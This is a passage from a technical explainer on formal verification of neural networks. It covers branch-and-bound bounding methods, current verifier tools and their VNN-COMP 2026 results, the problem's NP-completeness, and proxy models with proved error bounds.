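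A program can also split the input set. Li and colleagues' rule picks the input with the largest effect on the linear bound, measured by its coefficient times the width of its range. In the bound x₁ + 2, the coefficient of x₂ is zero, so the rule picks x₁. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives an upper limit of about 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right half. Cutting the right half at x₁ = 0.5 gives upper limits of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof, again with three pieces.

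Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It also needs a gap between the true outputs and the limit. For example, the neuron splits above prove the true property y ≤ 2, but input splitting never can. However small the pieces are, the one at the corner (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so the second neuron is unstable there. If that piece is a square with side d, the computed upper bound on y is 2 + d/2, which is always above 2.

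### Adding split constraints with β-CROWN

When the program sets a neuron to "on", it replaces h with z. CROWN then takes the extreme value over the whole input box, including inputs that turn the neuron off and so fall outside this case. A linear program would keep z ≥ 0 as a constraint, but CROWN cannot include it.

This makes the bounds looser. Xu and colleagues proved that it also makes branch and bound incomplete, since the search can be inconclusive even after splitting every neuron. They fixed this by solving a linear program when the search gets stuck, which also detects cases that contain no inputs.

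Wang and colleagues instead put the conditions into the bound itself, using a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Take the case in which both neurons are on. There y = 2x₁, and CROWN's lower limit over the whole square is −2. But z₁ and z₂ are at least 0 in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, everything on the right cancels and the lower limit becomes 0, which is exact for this case. The program uses gradient steps to find good multipliers and slopes α together. The multipliers need not be optimal, because any β ≥ 0 gives a correct limit.

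The program can also use the multipliers to detect empty cases. Suppose x₁ ranges only over [0.5, 1]. Either neuron can be off, but not both, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at least 1. If the program creates the case where both are off, it sets y = 0 and adds the terms for the two conditions. With β₁ = β₂ = β, the upper limit is −2βx₁, which is at most −β. As β grows, this limit decreases without bound, so no output can satisfy it. The case therefore contains no inputs, and the program can drop it.

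Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete when it splits ReLUs. The method also no longer needs a linear program for each case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a GPU can therefore bound thousands of cases at once by multiplying matrices.

A program can also stop the search early and keep the bounds it has. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. On one small convolutional network, CROWN alone proved robustness for 15.8% of the images, and β-CROWN with a limited search proved it for 72.7%. Attacks showed that no method could have proved more than 73.2%. On a larger network trained on colour photographs, CROWN already proved 24.1% out of a possible 24.8%, so splitting could add little.

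### How current tools combine these parts

α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois leads, applies the methods in order of cost. According to Li and colleagues, it usually begins with a search for counterexamples by projected gradient descent. If that finds nothing, it computes bounds without splitting. If these are too loose, it starts branch and bound and keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller pieces. The team's description in the VNN-COMP 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues also mentions cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and exact solvers for smaller networks. The joint inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is an example of a constraint that could serve as a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks when it splits neurons.

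PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is based on abstract interpretation, a method from software analysis that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. It uses several kinds of zonotope. For small networks it splits the inputs, and for larger ReLU networks it splits neurons on a GPU. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), its developers describe it as complete for ReLU-based networks, given enough time. The 2026 version can also check properties that involve several networks at once, and zonotopes help with this because they track how the networks' outputs depend on shared inputs.

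CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, verifies networks on their own and networks that control a physical system. Its distinctive step uses the coefficients that the input and output zonotopes share to shrink the input set to the part that might still be unsafe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) introduced this step.

In the small network, the first zonotope gives y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The error terms add at most 1, so an output above 2.5 requires x₁ > 0.5. CORA can discard the rest of the square, which is three quarters of it, and enclose the network again over the remaining strip. There z₁ and z₂ both range over [−0.5, 2], so the slope u/(u − l) is 0.8 and

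y = 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2(e₁ + e₂).

This is at most 2.4, so no unsafe outputs remain, and the property holds without any splits. The second zonotope encloses only the outputs of the strip, so it proves safety without enclosing the full reachable set.

CORA also uses the same coefficients to look for counterexamples. The output in the first zonotope is largest when x₁ = 1, whatever the value of x₂. Running the network on (1, 0) gives 2, which would disprove a property such as y ≤ 1.5.

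CORA combines refinement with splitting of inputs and neurons. Koller and colleagues found that refinement reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6% on the ACAS Xu benchmark and by 65.3% on a set of sentence classifiers. Each step took longer, so the average ACAS Xu run was no faster, although the slowest run took less than half as long. CORA uses approximate limits on the refined sets. In their tests on 45 ACAS Xu problems, computing exact limits with linear programs reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0 and made the runs hundreds of times slower. They prove that refinement is sound, meaning it never discards an unsafe input, but they do not prove that the search always ends.

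*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the star-set tool from Vanderbilt University. NNV3 refines its analysis by changing the method for the whole problem. In the competition, it first runs simulations, then tries a relaxed star method that is fast but loose, then a tighter approximation and, where possible, the exact method. On the small network, the approximate star reaches 3, so NNV3 would go on to the exact method and its four stars. The exact method makes NNV3 complete for ReLU networks. For problems that the exact method can't handle, NNV3 has a separate statistical mode.

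NNV3 mainly adds new kinds of star for video, graph-structured data such as power grids, and networks whose weights are uncertain, for example because of rounding. Tumlin and colleagues tested uncertain weights on a digit classifier by letting every weight in one layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Over-approximation left the other 31 undecided.

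### Smooth activations and attention layers

The completeness results above depend on the ReLU being linear on each side of zero. Smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid have no linear pieces, but a verifier can still enclose them between two lines over a given input range. If the curve is concave over that range, the chord between its endpoints is a valid lower line and a tangent is a valid upper line. If it is convex, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If the range includes both concave and convex parts, the verifier needs one line that stays above the whole curve and one that stays below it, such as suitably chosen tangents.

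Splitting makes these lines tighter but never exact. For tanh between 0 and 2, the chord lies up to 0.28 below the curve. After a split at 1, the largest gaps are about 0.08 and 0.04, and further splits shrink them more. As with input splitting at the corner (1, 1), enough splits will in principle prove the property if the outputs stay clear of the unsafe set, but the search may never end if they come right up to its edge. Koller and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can solve the verification problem for neural networks in general.

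Smooth functions have no obvious split point, unlike a ReLU, which can be split at zero. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compute good split points before verification and store them in a lookup table. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN.

Curved boundaries are another option. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) fit quadratic inequalities to sample points of a function such as tanh. An inequality that holds at the samples could fail between them, so they prove each one over the whole range before using it. For tanh, the proof uses a polynomial approximation and a bound on its error. Quadratic inequalities can describe a ReLU exactly, so there Khalife et al. tighten the result by linking neurons to each other and using narrower limits.

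Attention layers, the main component of transformer networks, add another difficulty. They compute scores by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, and multiply again. A product of two varying numbers is not linear, even though each number alone may be. α,β-CROWN encloses products with a standard set of four planes, the McCormick envelope. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, two of them are

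ab ≥ a + b − 1 and ab ≤ a − b + 1.

When a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the four planes allow any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. When a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the planes allow 0 to 0.5 at the centre, where the true product is 0.25. Halving both ranges makes the gap four times smaller, but as with tanh, it never disappears.

α,β-CROWN handles softmax and matrix products, so it can bound transformers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes work on transformers as just beginning, and the tool's 2026 description includes them. Tumlin and colleagues do not list attention layers among those that NNV3 supports. None of these tools is complete for such networks in the sense that they are for ReLU networks, and the transformers in the competition's vision benchmark are small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

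## What verification costs

Tighter bounds and better splitting rules delay the exponential growth in running time, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that no method will avoid it in every case.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether an input set contains an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, even for simple properties. The problem is in NP because, given the activation pattern of a violating input, a single linear program can confirm that such an input exists. It is NP-complete because a program can also efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves every case of any NP-complete problem, including many in scheduling, routing and logic, in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

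The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, a set of test problems for VNN-COMP, uses the same idea to turn random formulas into networks with one hidden layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v ReLU neurons and two outputs. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

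The following construction needs exactly that many neurons.

1. Each clause gets one neuron that detects whether the clause fails. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1. For every other combination of zeros and ones it is 0.
2. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. For inputs of zeros and ones, it equals 1 only if every clause holds.
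3. Each variable x gets two neurons, which compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum over all variables.
4. The unsafe set contains the outputs with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

The second output, y₂, rules out inputs that are neither true nor false. For example, no true or false values of a and b satisfy all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", but the input a = b = 0.5 sets every clause neuron to 0 and gives y₁ = 1. This input does not count as a violation because y₂ is also 1.

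The network therefore has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that settled all such networks quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly. The benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 networks. NNV found a violating input for each of the 50 solvable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 networks safe. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick answers for particular networks.

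### What makes a problem expensive

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and a verifier can treat it as linear. The formula

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

gives the same value with two neurons that are both unstable. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter makes problems harder in this general way, by replacing a network with an equivalent one that has more unstable neurons. On their 120 competition problems, which include some unaltered networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 and PyRAT settled 94, although the altered networks had three times the time limit.

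The number of inputs matters most when a verifier splits the input set. Cutting each side of a box into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces for two inputs and 10 billion for five.

A larger input set makes more neurons unstable and each enclosure looser. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested a sigmoid network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. With both inputs between −0.25 and 0.25, a single zonotope was enough to prove the property. A single zonotope was not enough for ±0.375, and the proof for ±1 took 64 pieces.

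The computation needed also depends on how close the property is to failing. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) describes branch and bound in terms of a margin, a lower limit on how far the outputs stay from the unsafe set. The search ends when the margin is positive in every case. Linear bounds prove y ≤ 3 for the small network without splitting, but they need three cases to prove y ≤ 2.5, which is closer to the network's largest output of 2. Proving y ≤ 2.01 with input splitting requires a piece no wider than 0.02 at the corner (1, 1), because the upper bound there exceeds 2 by half the piece's side.

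Properties that only just fail are also hard, because few inputs violate them. The property y ≤ 1.5 fails on 14% of the square's area, but y ≤ 1.99 fails on only about 0.25%.

Each proof covers one input set, and many applications need a large number of proofs. A controller creates a new verification problem each time it acts. Researchers who measure the robustness of an image classifier usually pose one problem for each of thousands of test images. If the property allows any three pixels of a 784-pixel image to change, a single image has about 80 million possible sets of three pixels. Verifiers reduce this number by proving the property for larger groups of pixels, each of which covers all the triples inside it, but tens of thousands of problems per image can remain.

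### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the best available comparison of verifiers, because its organisers run all of them on the same problems. Each team picks one of three types of Amazon cloud machine that cost the same. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Whoever proposes a set of problems sets a time limit for each problem, and the rules cap the total at six hours per set.

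A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. The best tool on each set gets 100 and the others get proportional scores, so all sets count equally. Speed earns no bonus, so the scores reflect how many problems a tool can solve within the limits.

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with an AI coding agent. PyRAT followed with 1,814, and NeuralSAT, which borrows techniques from solvers for logical formulas, with 1,726.

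| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

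PyRAT and Vibecheck settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The first 45 problems in the 2026 list of running times all ended in proofs. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each, and nnenum, which runs without a GPU, took between 1 and 78 seconds.

VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014. The 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

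The vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, and their properties allow each pixel to change by at most one level on the usual 256-level scale. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of the properties and Vibecheck 55.5%. The time limits were shorter than for VGG16, and the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the problem set, had removed problems provable with simple linear bounds. The products and softmax functions in attention layers also make the bounds looser.

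A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the designers of this set had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it can hardly expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the remaining problems are easy.

The competition also included a verifier that does not split. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen, searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Because the designers of some benchmark sets filter out easy cases, the share of provable properties that need no splitting is probably higher in practice.

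### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training can make verification easier by including bounds on the network's outputs in the training objective, but complete verifiers still time out on some inputs to these networks. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer, and these alone took about 35 days of machine time.

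In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
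| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

Widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so timeouts don't depend on network size alone. Surprisingly, the larger input sets caused fewer timeouts. A likely reason is that training for larger input changes produces networks with more stable neurons. These networks are also much less accurate, and misclassified images need no proof.

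The timeouts make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN left 14.3% of its images undecided. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%.

Kaulen turned these results into a competition set of 60 problems, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

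### Faster searches and more hardware

The most successful way to reduce running time has been to bound many cases at once on a GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* puts the number of cases per pass at up to hundreds of thousands. But in the worst case each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so a thousandfold speed-up makes up for only about ten more neurons (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

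A program can also examine fewer cases. Ren and colleagues observed that the margin usually rises with each split, so most of the bounds computed before reaching a proved case are unnecessary. Their tool splits several neurons at once until it finds a case it can prove, then searches backwards for the earliest one. On 500 problems with image classifiers, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team mentions a method that discards the parts of a case already known to be safe. It reduced running time by more than half on problems about the stability of controlled systems.

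Verifying a large network can also exhaust GPU memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes two ways to divide the work between two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. For a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, it lowered peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But in deeper networks, tight bounds for neurons in the middle layers would require constant communication between the GPUs, so the program uses looser interval bounds there. On digit classifiers, this loosened the final bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six. The bounds were still sound, but far too loose to be useful.

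The other approach, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights and reassembles them one layer at a time. Like the first approach, it saves memory but not time. The bounds are identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, but the method saved no memory during branch and bound. On a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the adjustable slopes for 4,096 simultaneous cases took up about 1.5 GB, and each GPU had to store all of them.

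### Checking only the boundary

If a network is invertible over the input set, a verifier may need to enclose only the outputs of the set's boundary. An invertible continuous function on a closed and bounded set maps the set's boundary to the boundary of the output set. If the boundary's outputs all lie in a safe set without holes, such as a box, the interior's outputs must lie there too.

The invertibility condition is necessary. The spike network from the first section is not invertible, since it outputs 0 at both ends of its input interval and 2 near the middle. Checking only the ends would miss the spike.

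Liang and colleagues use intervals to check that the determinant of the network's matrix of derivatives is never zero over the input set. This shows only that the network is invertible near each point, but that is enough for the boundary argument. For a network with two inputs, two outputs and five tanh neurons, they needed 400 pieces of the boundary instead of 10,000 pieces of the whole square. On the sigmoid network with inputs between −1 and 1, the method needed 20 pieces instead of 64, and the time fell from 0.74 to 0.06 seconds. On a neural ODE, a network that defines a differential equation, the time fell from 671 to 221 seconds.

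The saving from checking only the boundary of the input box shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. If each side of a box with n inputs is split into k parts, the whole box has kⁿ pieces and its boundary has 2n·kⁿ⁻¹, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n. With five inputs and ten parts per side, both have 100,000 pieces. The input box for a 784-pixel image has 1,568 boundary faces before any splitting.

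The determinant test also requires a network that has as many outputs as inputs and is differentiable, so it does not work for ReLU networks. If a network is invertible only on part of the input set, the verifier can skip the interior of that part. This let Liang and colleagues reduce one problem from 40,000 pieces to 9,071, but they first had to test all 40,000 for invertibility.

### Sharing proofs between queries

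Many questions about the same image lead to similar values inside the network. A verifier can therefore store a template, a set of values at some layer for which it has already proved the property. If the values for a new question lie inside the template, the verifier can skip the rest of the network.

For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, one template is the box where h₁ and h₂ are both between 0 and 1.25. Inputs with x₁ in [0, 0.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5] give hidden values between 0 and 1, so the template proves the property for them. With x₁ in [0, 0.75] and x₂ in [0.5, 0.75], h₁ can reach 1.5, so the template does not apply, even though h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.75 there.

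*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) estimates when templates save time. In a network with L layers that take equally long, a template at layer k that covers a fraction ρ of the questions saves about ρ(L − k)/L of the time, minus the time to build and check templates. In a network with seven layers, a template at layer 3 that covers 80% of the questions saves at most 46% of the time. A template in an earlier layer saves more each time it applies, but it usually applies less often.

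Unstable neurons limit this method too. A neuron that is unstable for a question is also unstable in any template that covers that question. If different questions make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that the verifier probably can't prove the property.

Das and colleagues tested 750,000 questions per network, all about changes to a few pixels in ten images. Templates at two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. On some CIFAR-10 networks without certified training, the templates covered none of the questions, so checking the templates only added time. Their tool FastCert first tries 200 questions per image and uses templates only where they are likely to help. It was up to 2.10 times faster than verification without templates. Where templates could not help, the trial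 slowed verification by 1.6% on average. The tests covered only incomplete verification, and each template was used only for questions about a single image.

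## Proxy models with a proved error bound

A smaller network is usually easier to verify, so an engineer may want to analyse one in place of the original. Let f be the original network and g a proxy with the same input and output spaces, such as a smaller network trained to imitate f. A proof about g can be extended to f if the verifier also has a bound on how far apart their outputs can be.

### The error bound and the transfer rule

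For an input set X, the error bound is

ρ = sup over x in X of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖,

where sup is the smallest number that no value exceeds and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Both networks receive the same x, so ρ is the largest gap between their outputs for the same input.

By the transfer rule, every output of f over X lies within ρ of some output of g over X. This holds because, for any x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ρ by definition, and g(x) is an output of g. A verifier can therefore enclose the outputs of g over X and extend the enclosure by ρ in every direction. If the extended enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, f is safe over X.

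Any upper bound on ρ is enough for the proof, but the largest gap found in a finite set of tests is not, because it may be below ρ.

The four formulas for the small network combine into y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). A simple proxy is g = x₁ + 0.5, which has no ReLU neurons. The difference f − g is max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 at the centre of the square to 0.5 on its edges, so ρ = 0.5. The proxy's outputs range over [−0.5, 1.5]. Extending this interval by 0.5 on each side gives [−1, 2], which proves y ≤ 2.5. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is 1 too low, because the network's smallest output is 0.

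The outputs of g also lie within ρ of the outputs of f. If the verifier knows the outputs of g exactly, the extended set therefore reaches at most 2ρ beyond the outputs of f. The proof is then certain to succeed if ρ is less than half the distance between the outputs of f and the unsafe set, so the proxy should be built to meet that bound.

If the extended set overlaps the unsafe set, the original network may or may not be safe, but the proxy can still help find inputs to test. For the property y ≤ 1.5, the proxy's output is largest at x₁ = 1. The original network outputs 2 at (1, 0), which violates the property.

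Properties that compare outputs need a larger margin. If each score differs by at most ρ between the two networks, the gap between two scores can differ by up to 2ρ. The bound therefore guarantees that f assigns the same label as g only where the top score in g exceeds every other score by more than 2ρ.

### A published rule with half the radius

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) defines the error bound as above but calls it "model reduction precision". Its Proposition 1 gives the transfer rule with a ball of radius ρ/2 instead of ρ. The only proof given is a remark that the result follows directly from the definition, which is incorrect.

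The small network is a counterexample. Half of its ρ is 0.25, so under the proposition its outputs would lie in [−0.75, 1.75]. But the network outputs 2 whenever x₁ = 1. A verifier that used the halved radius would wrongly certify that y ≤ 1.9.

The mistake is in both the preprint and the version published in the proceedings of a 2022 control conference. The published version repeats ρ/2 in the algorithm for control loops, which the paper applies to a cruise-control system. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022), uses the correct radius. It bounds the original network's output by the small network's output plus and minus the whole error.

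Halving would be valid for a one-output network if the errors all had the same sign and the proxy were first shifted by the midpoint of their range. For example, the proxy x₁ is too low by between 0 and 1, so its ρ is 1. Adding 0.5 gives the proxy x₁ + 0.5, whose ρ is 0.5. A verifier can avoid the shift by keeping the lowest and highest differences separately. The proxy x₁ has outputs in [−1, 1], and adding differences in [0, 1] again gives [−1, 2].

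### The merged network

The error bound depends on two networks, but most verifiers analyse one network at a time. Xiang and Shao therefore merge f and g into a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x). They assume that f and g have the same input and output dimensions and that f has at least as many layers as g.

1. The first layer stacks the first weight matrices of f and g, so both parts receive the same input.
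2. Each following layer places the two weight matrices in separate blocks, with zeros elsewhere, so the two computations run side by side without mixing.
3. If g has fewer layers, extra layers copy its last hidden values unchanged until f catches up.
4. The next layer computes the two outputs.
5. A final layer subtracts the output of g from the output of f.

The error bound is then the greatest length of any vector in the merged network's output reachable set. Any reachability tool that handles the original network can compute this set if it also supports the copying layers. If the tool returns the exact set as flat-sided pieces, the program only has to check their corners, because vector length is a convex function. If the tool returns an over-approximation, the result is an upper limit on ρ, which is enough for the transfer rule. Since 2026 the competition's VNN-LIB 2.0 format has also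 allowed a single query to cover several networks.

For the small network and g = x₁ + 0.5, the merged network has the neurons h₁ and h₂, a copy of x₁, and the output h₁ + h₂ − x₁ − 0.5. The exact method splits both neurons and finds four pieces:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | f − g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| On | Off | x₂ − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Off | On | −x₂ − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
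| Off | Off | −x₁ − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |

Subtracting separate output ranges would give a much looser bound because it ignores that both networks receive the same x₁. Interval arithmetic puts f in [0, 4] and g in [−0.5, 1.5], so it limits the difference only to [−1.5, 4.5] and ρ to 4.5.

Xiang and Shao call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs for the same input never differ by more than ε. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, where two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other. The formula that Xiang and Shao compute compares outputs for the same input and agrees with ρ, but two of their printed definitions differ from it. One takes the largest distance between any output of one network and any output of the other, which would be 2.5 for the small network and its proxy. The other defines the error as the supremum of all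 valid ε, which is infinite because any number above a valid ε is also valid.

### Why computing ρ can cost as much as a direct proof

The main objection to this method is that the merged network contains the whole original network. Every activation pattern of f over X is part of at least one pattern of the merged network, so exact analysis of the merged network produces at least as many pieces as exact analysis of f. Computing ρ exactly can therefore take longer than verifying f, and the proxy still needs verifying afterwards.

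Branch and bound has the same problem on the small network. Proving y ≤ 2.5 directly took five bounds and ended with three cases. To prove it through the proxy, whose largest output is 1.5, the verifier has to show that f − g ≤ 1. Linear bounding gives only f − g ≤ 1.5 for the whole square, and the bound is still 1.5 after a split on the first neuron. The verifier has to split both halves again, for a total of seven bounds and four cases.

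No method can avoid this difficulty for every pair of networks. If g is the network that always outputs 0, then ρ is the length of the largest output of f, so a program that could quickly bound ρ for any pair could also quickly bound the outputs of any single network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by at least a given ε is NP-complete, which works by translating single-network verification into this problem.

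### The break-even condition

A proxy can still save time if one error bound serves many queries. Suppose there are n queries, each with an input set inside X. Let F be the average time to verify a query on the original, G the average time on the proxy, and R the time to compute ρ. The proxy will leave some queries open, and these go back to the original. Let s be the share of the original's total running time that belongs to the queries the proxy does settle. The proxy saves time if

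R + nG + (1 − s)nF < nF, which is the same as R < n(sF − G).

For example, let F be 80 seconds and G half a second, and suppose computing ρ takes as long as 100 direct proofs, or 8,000 seconds. If the proxy settles every query, it saves time overall from the 101st query onwards. If s is only 0.2, it does so from the 517th. If sF is smaller than G, it never saves time.

Xiang and Shao's experiment with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks allows a rough check. They replaced 27 of the networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with proxies that had two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Then they checked the third property, which concerns an intruder straight ahead. They extended the unsafe set by the error, which is equivalent to extending the output set.

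| Result | Networks | Error bound | Time to verify the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved through the proxy | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s |
| Safe, but the proxy left it open | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s |
| Unsafe, so the proxy left it open | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s |

Among the safe networks, the proxy succeeded whenever the error bound was at most 0.0254 and failed whenever it was larger. The failures included the five networks that took longest to verify directly. Checking all 27 proxies took 13 seconds, and verifying the nine unresolved cases on the original networks took another 1,792 seconds. The total of 1,805 seconds is about 19% less than the 2,238 seconds needed to verify every original network directly.

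Xiang and Shao conclude that the proxies reduced the total time significantly, but their table leaves out the time to compute the error bounds. Here s is about 0.2, and each bound serves a single query. For the proxies to save time, the 27 bounds had to take less than 433 seconds in total, or 16 seconds each. The originals, which form the larger part of each merged network, took 83 seconds on average. The experiment therefore does not show that the proxies saved any time.

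Faster verifiers also make it harder for a proxy to save time overall. PyRAT's 2026 running times on the ACAS Xu networks are a few seconds, so a proxy can save little there.

### Reusing the bound and accepting a loose one

A proxy is most promising for a long series of queries with different input sets, all inside X, such as the queries from a controller. Xiang and Shao say that a program normally computes ρ once, before the analysis of the control loop begins. If the queries differ only in their unsafe sets, a proxy helps less, because a verifier can reuse the original network's reachable set too.

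A larger X lets the proxy be reused for more queries, but it makes ρ harder to compute and can increase it. If the small network's inputs ranged over [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1], the difference max(|x₁|, |x₂|) − 0.5 would reach 1.5, so the error bound of the same proxy would triple. The proxy gives no guarantee for queries outside X, even if it imitates the original well there.

If the proxy's outputs stay at least a distance m from the unsafe set, the verifier only needs to prove that ρ is less than m, and it can stop once it has. For the property y ≤ 5, the proxy's largest output is 1.5, which leaves a margin of 3.5. Linear bounds place f − g between −0.5 and 1.5 without any splitting, so ρ is at most 1.5, well within the margin.

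For a single query this gains nothing, since the same linear bounds applied to f give y ≤ 3 and prove the property directly. It helps only when the loose bound is reused on other queries. An error bound is also meaningful only when compared with a margin. In another of Xiang and Shao's experiments, the error bound between a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and its proxy was 26.12. That bound could be harmless or useless, depending on how far the outputs stay from the unsafe set.

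### Bounding the difference layer by layer

When two networks are nearly the same, the difference between their outputs can be much easier to bound than either output. Engineers create such pairs when they prune a network (remove weights or neurons that matter little) or round its weights to save memory. The merged network makes poor use of the similarity because each copy of a neuron gets its own approximation error.

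An extreme case is a network merged with an identical copy of itself. The zonotope for the small network in the earlier example is y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The copy has the same formula with new error coefficients e₃ and e₄. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels x₁ + 1 but leaves (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/2, which ranges over [−2, 2], although the true difference is 0.

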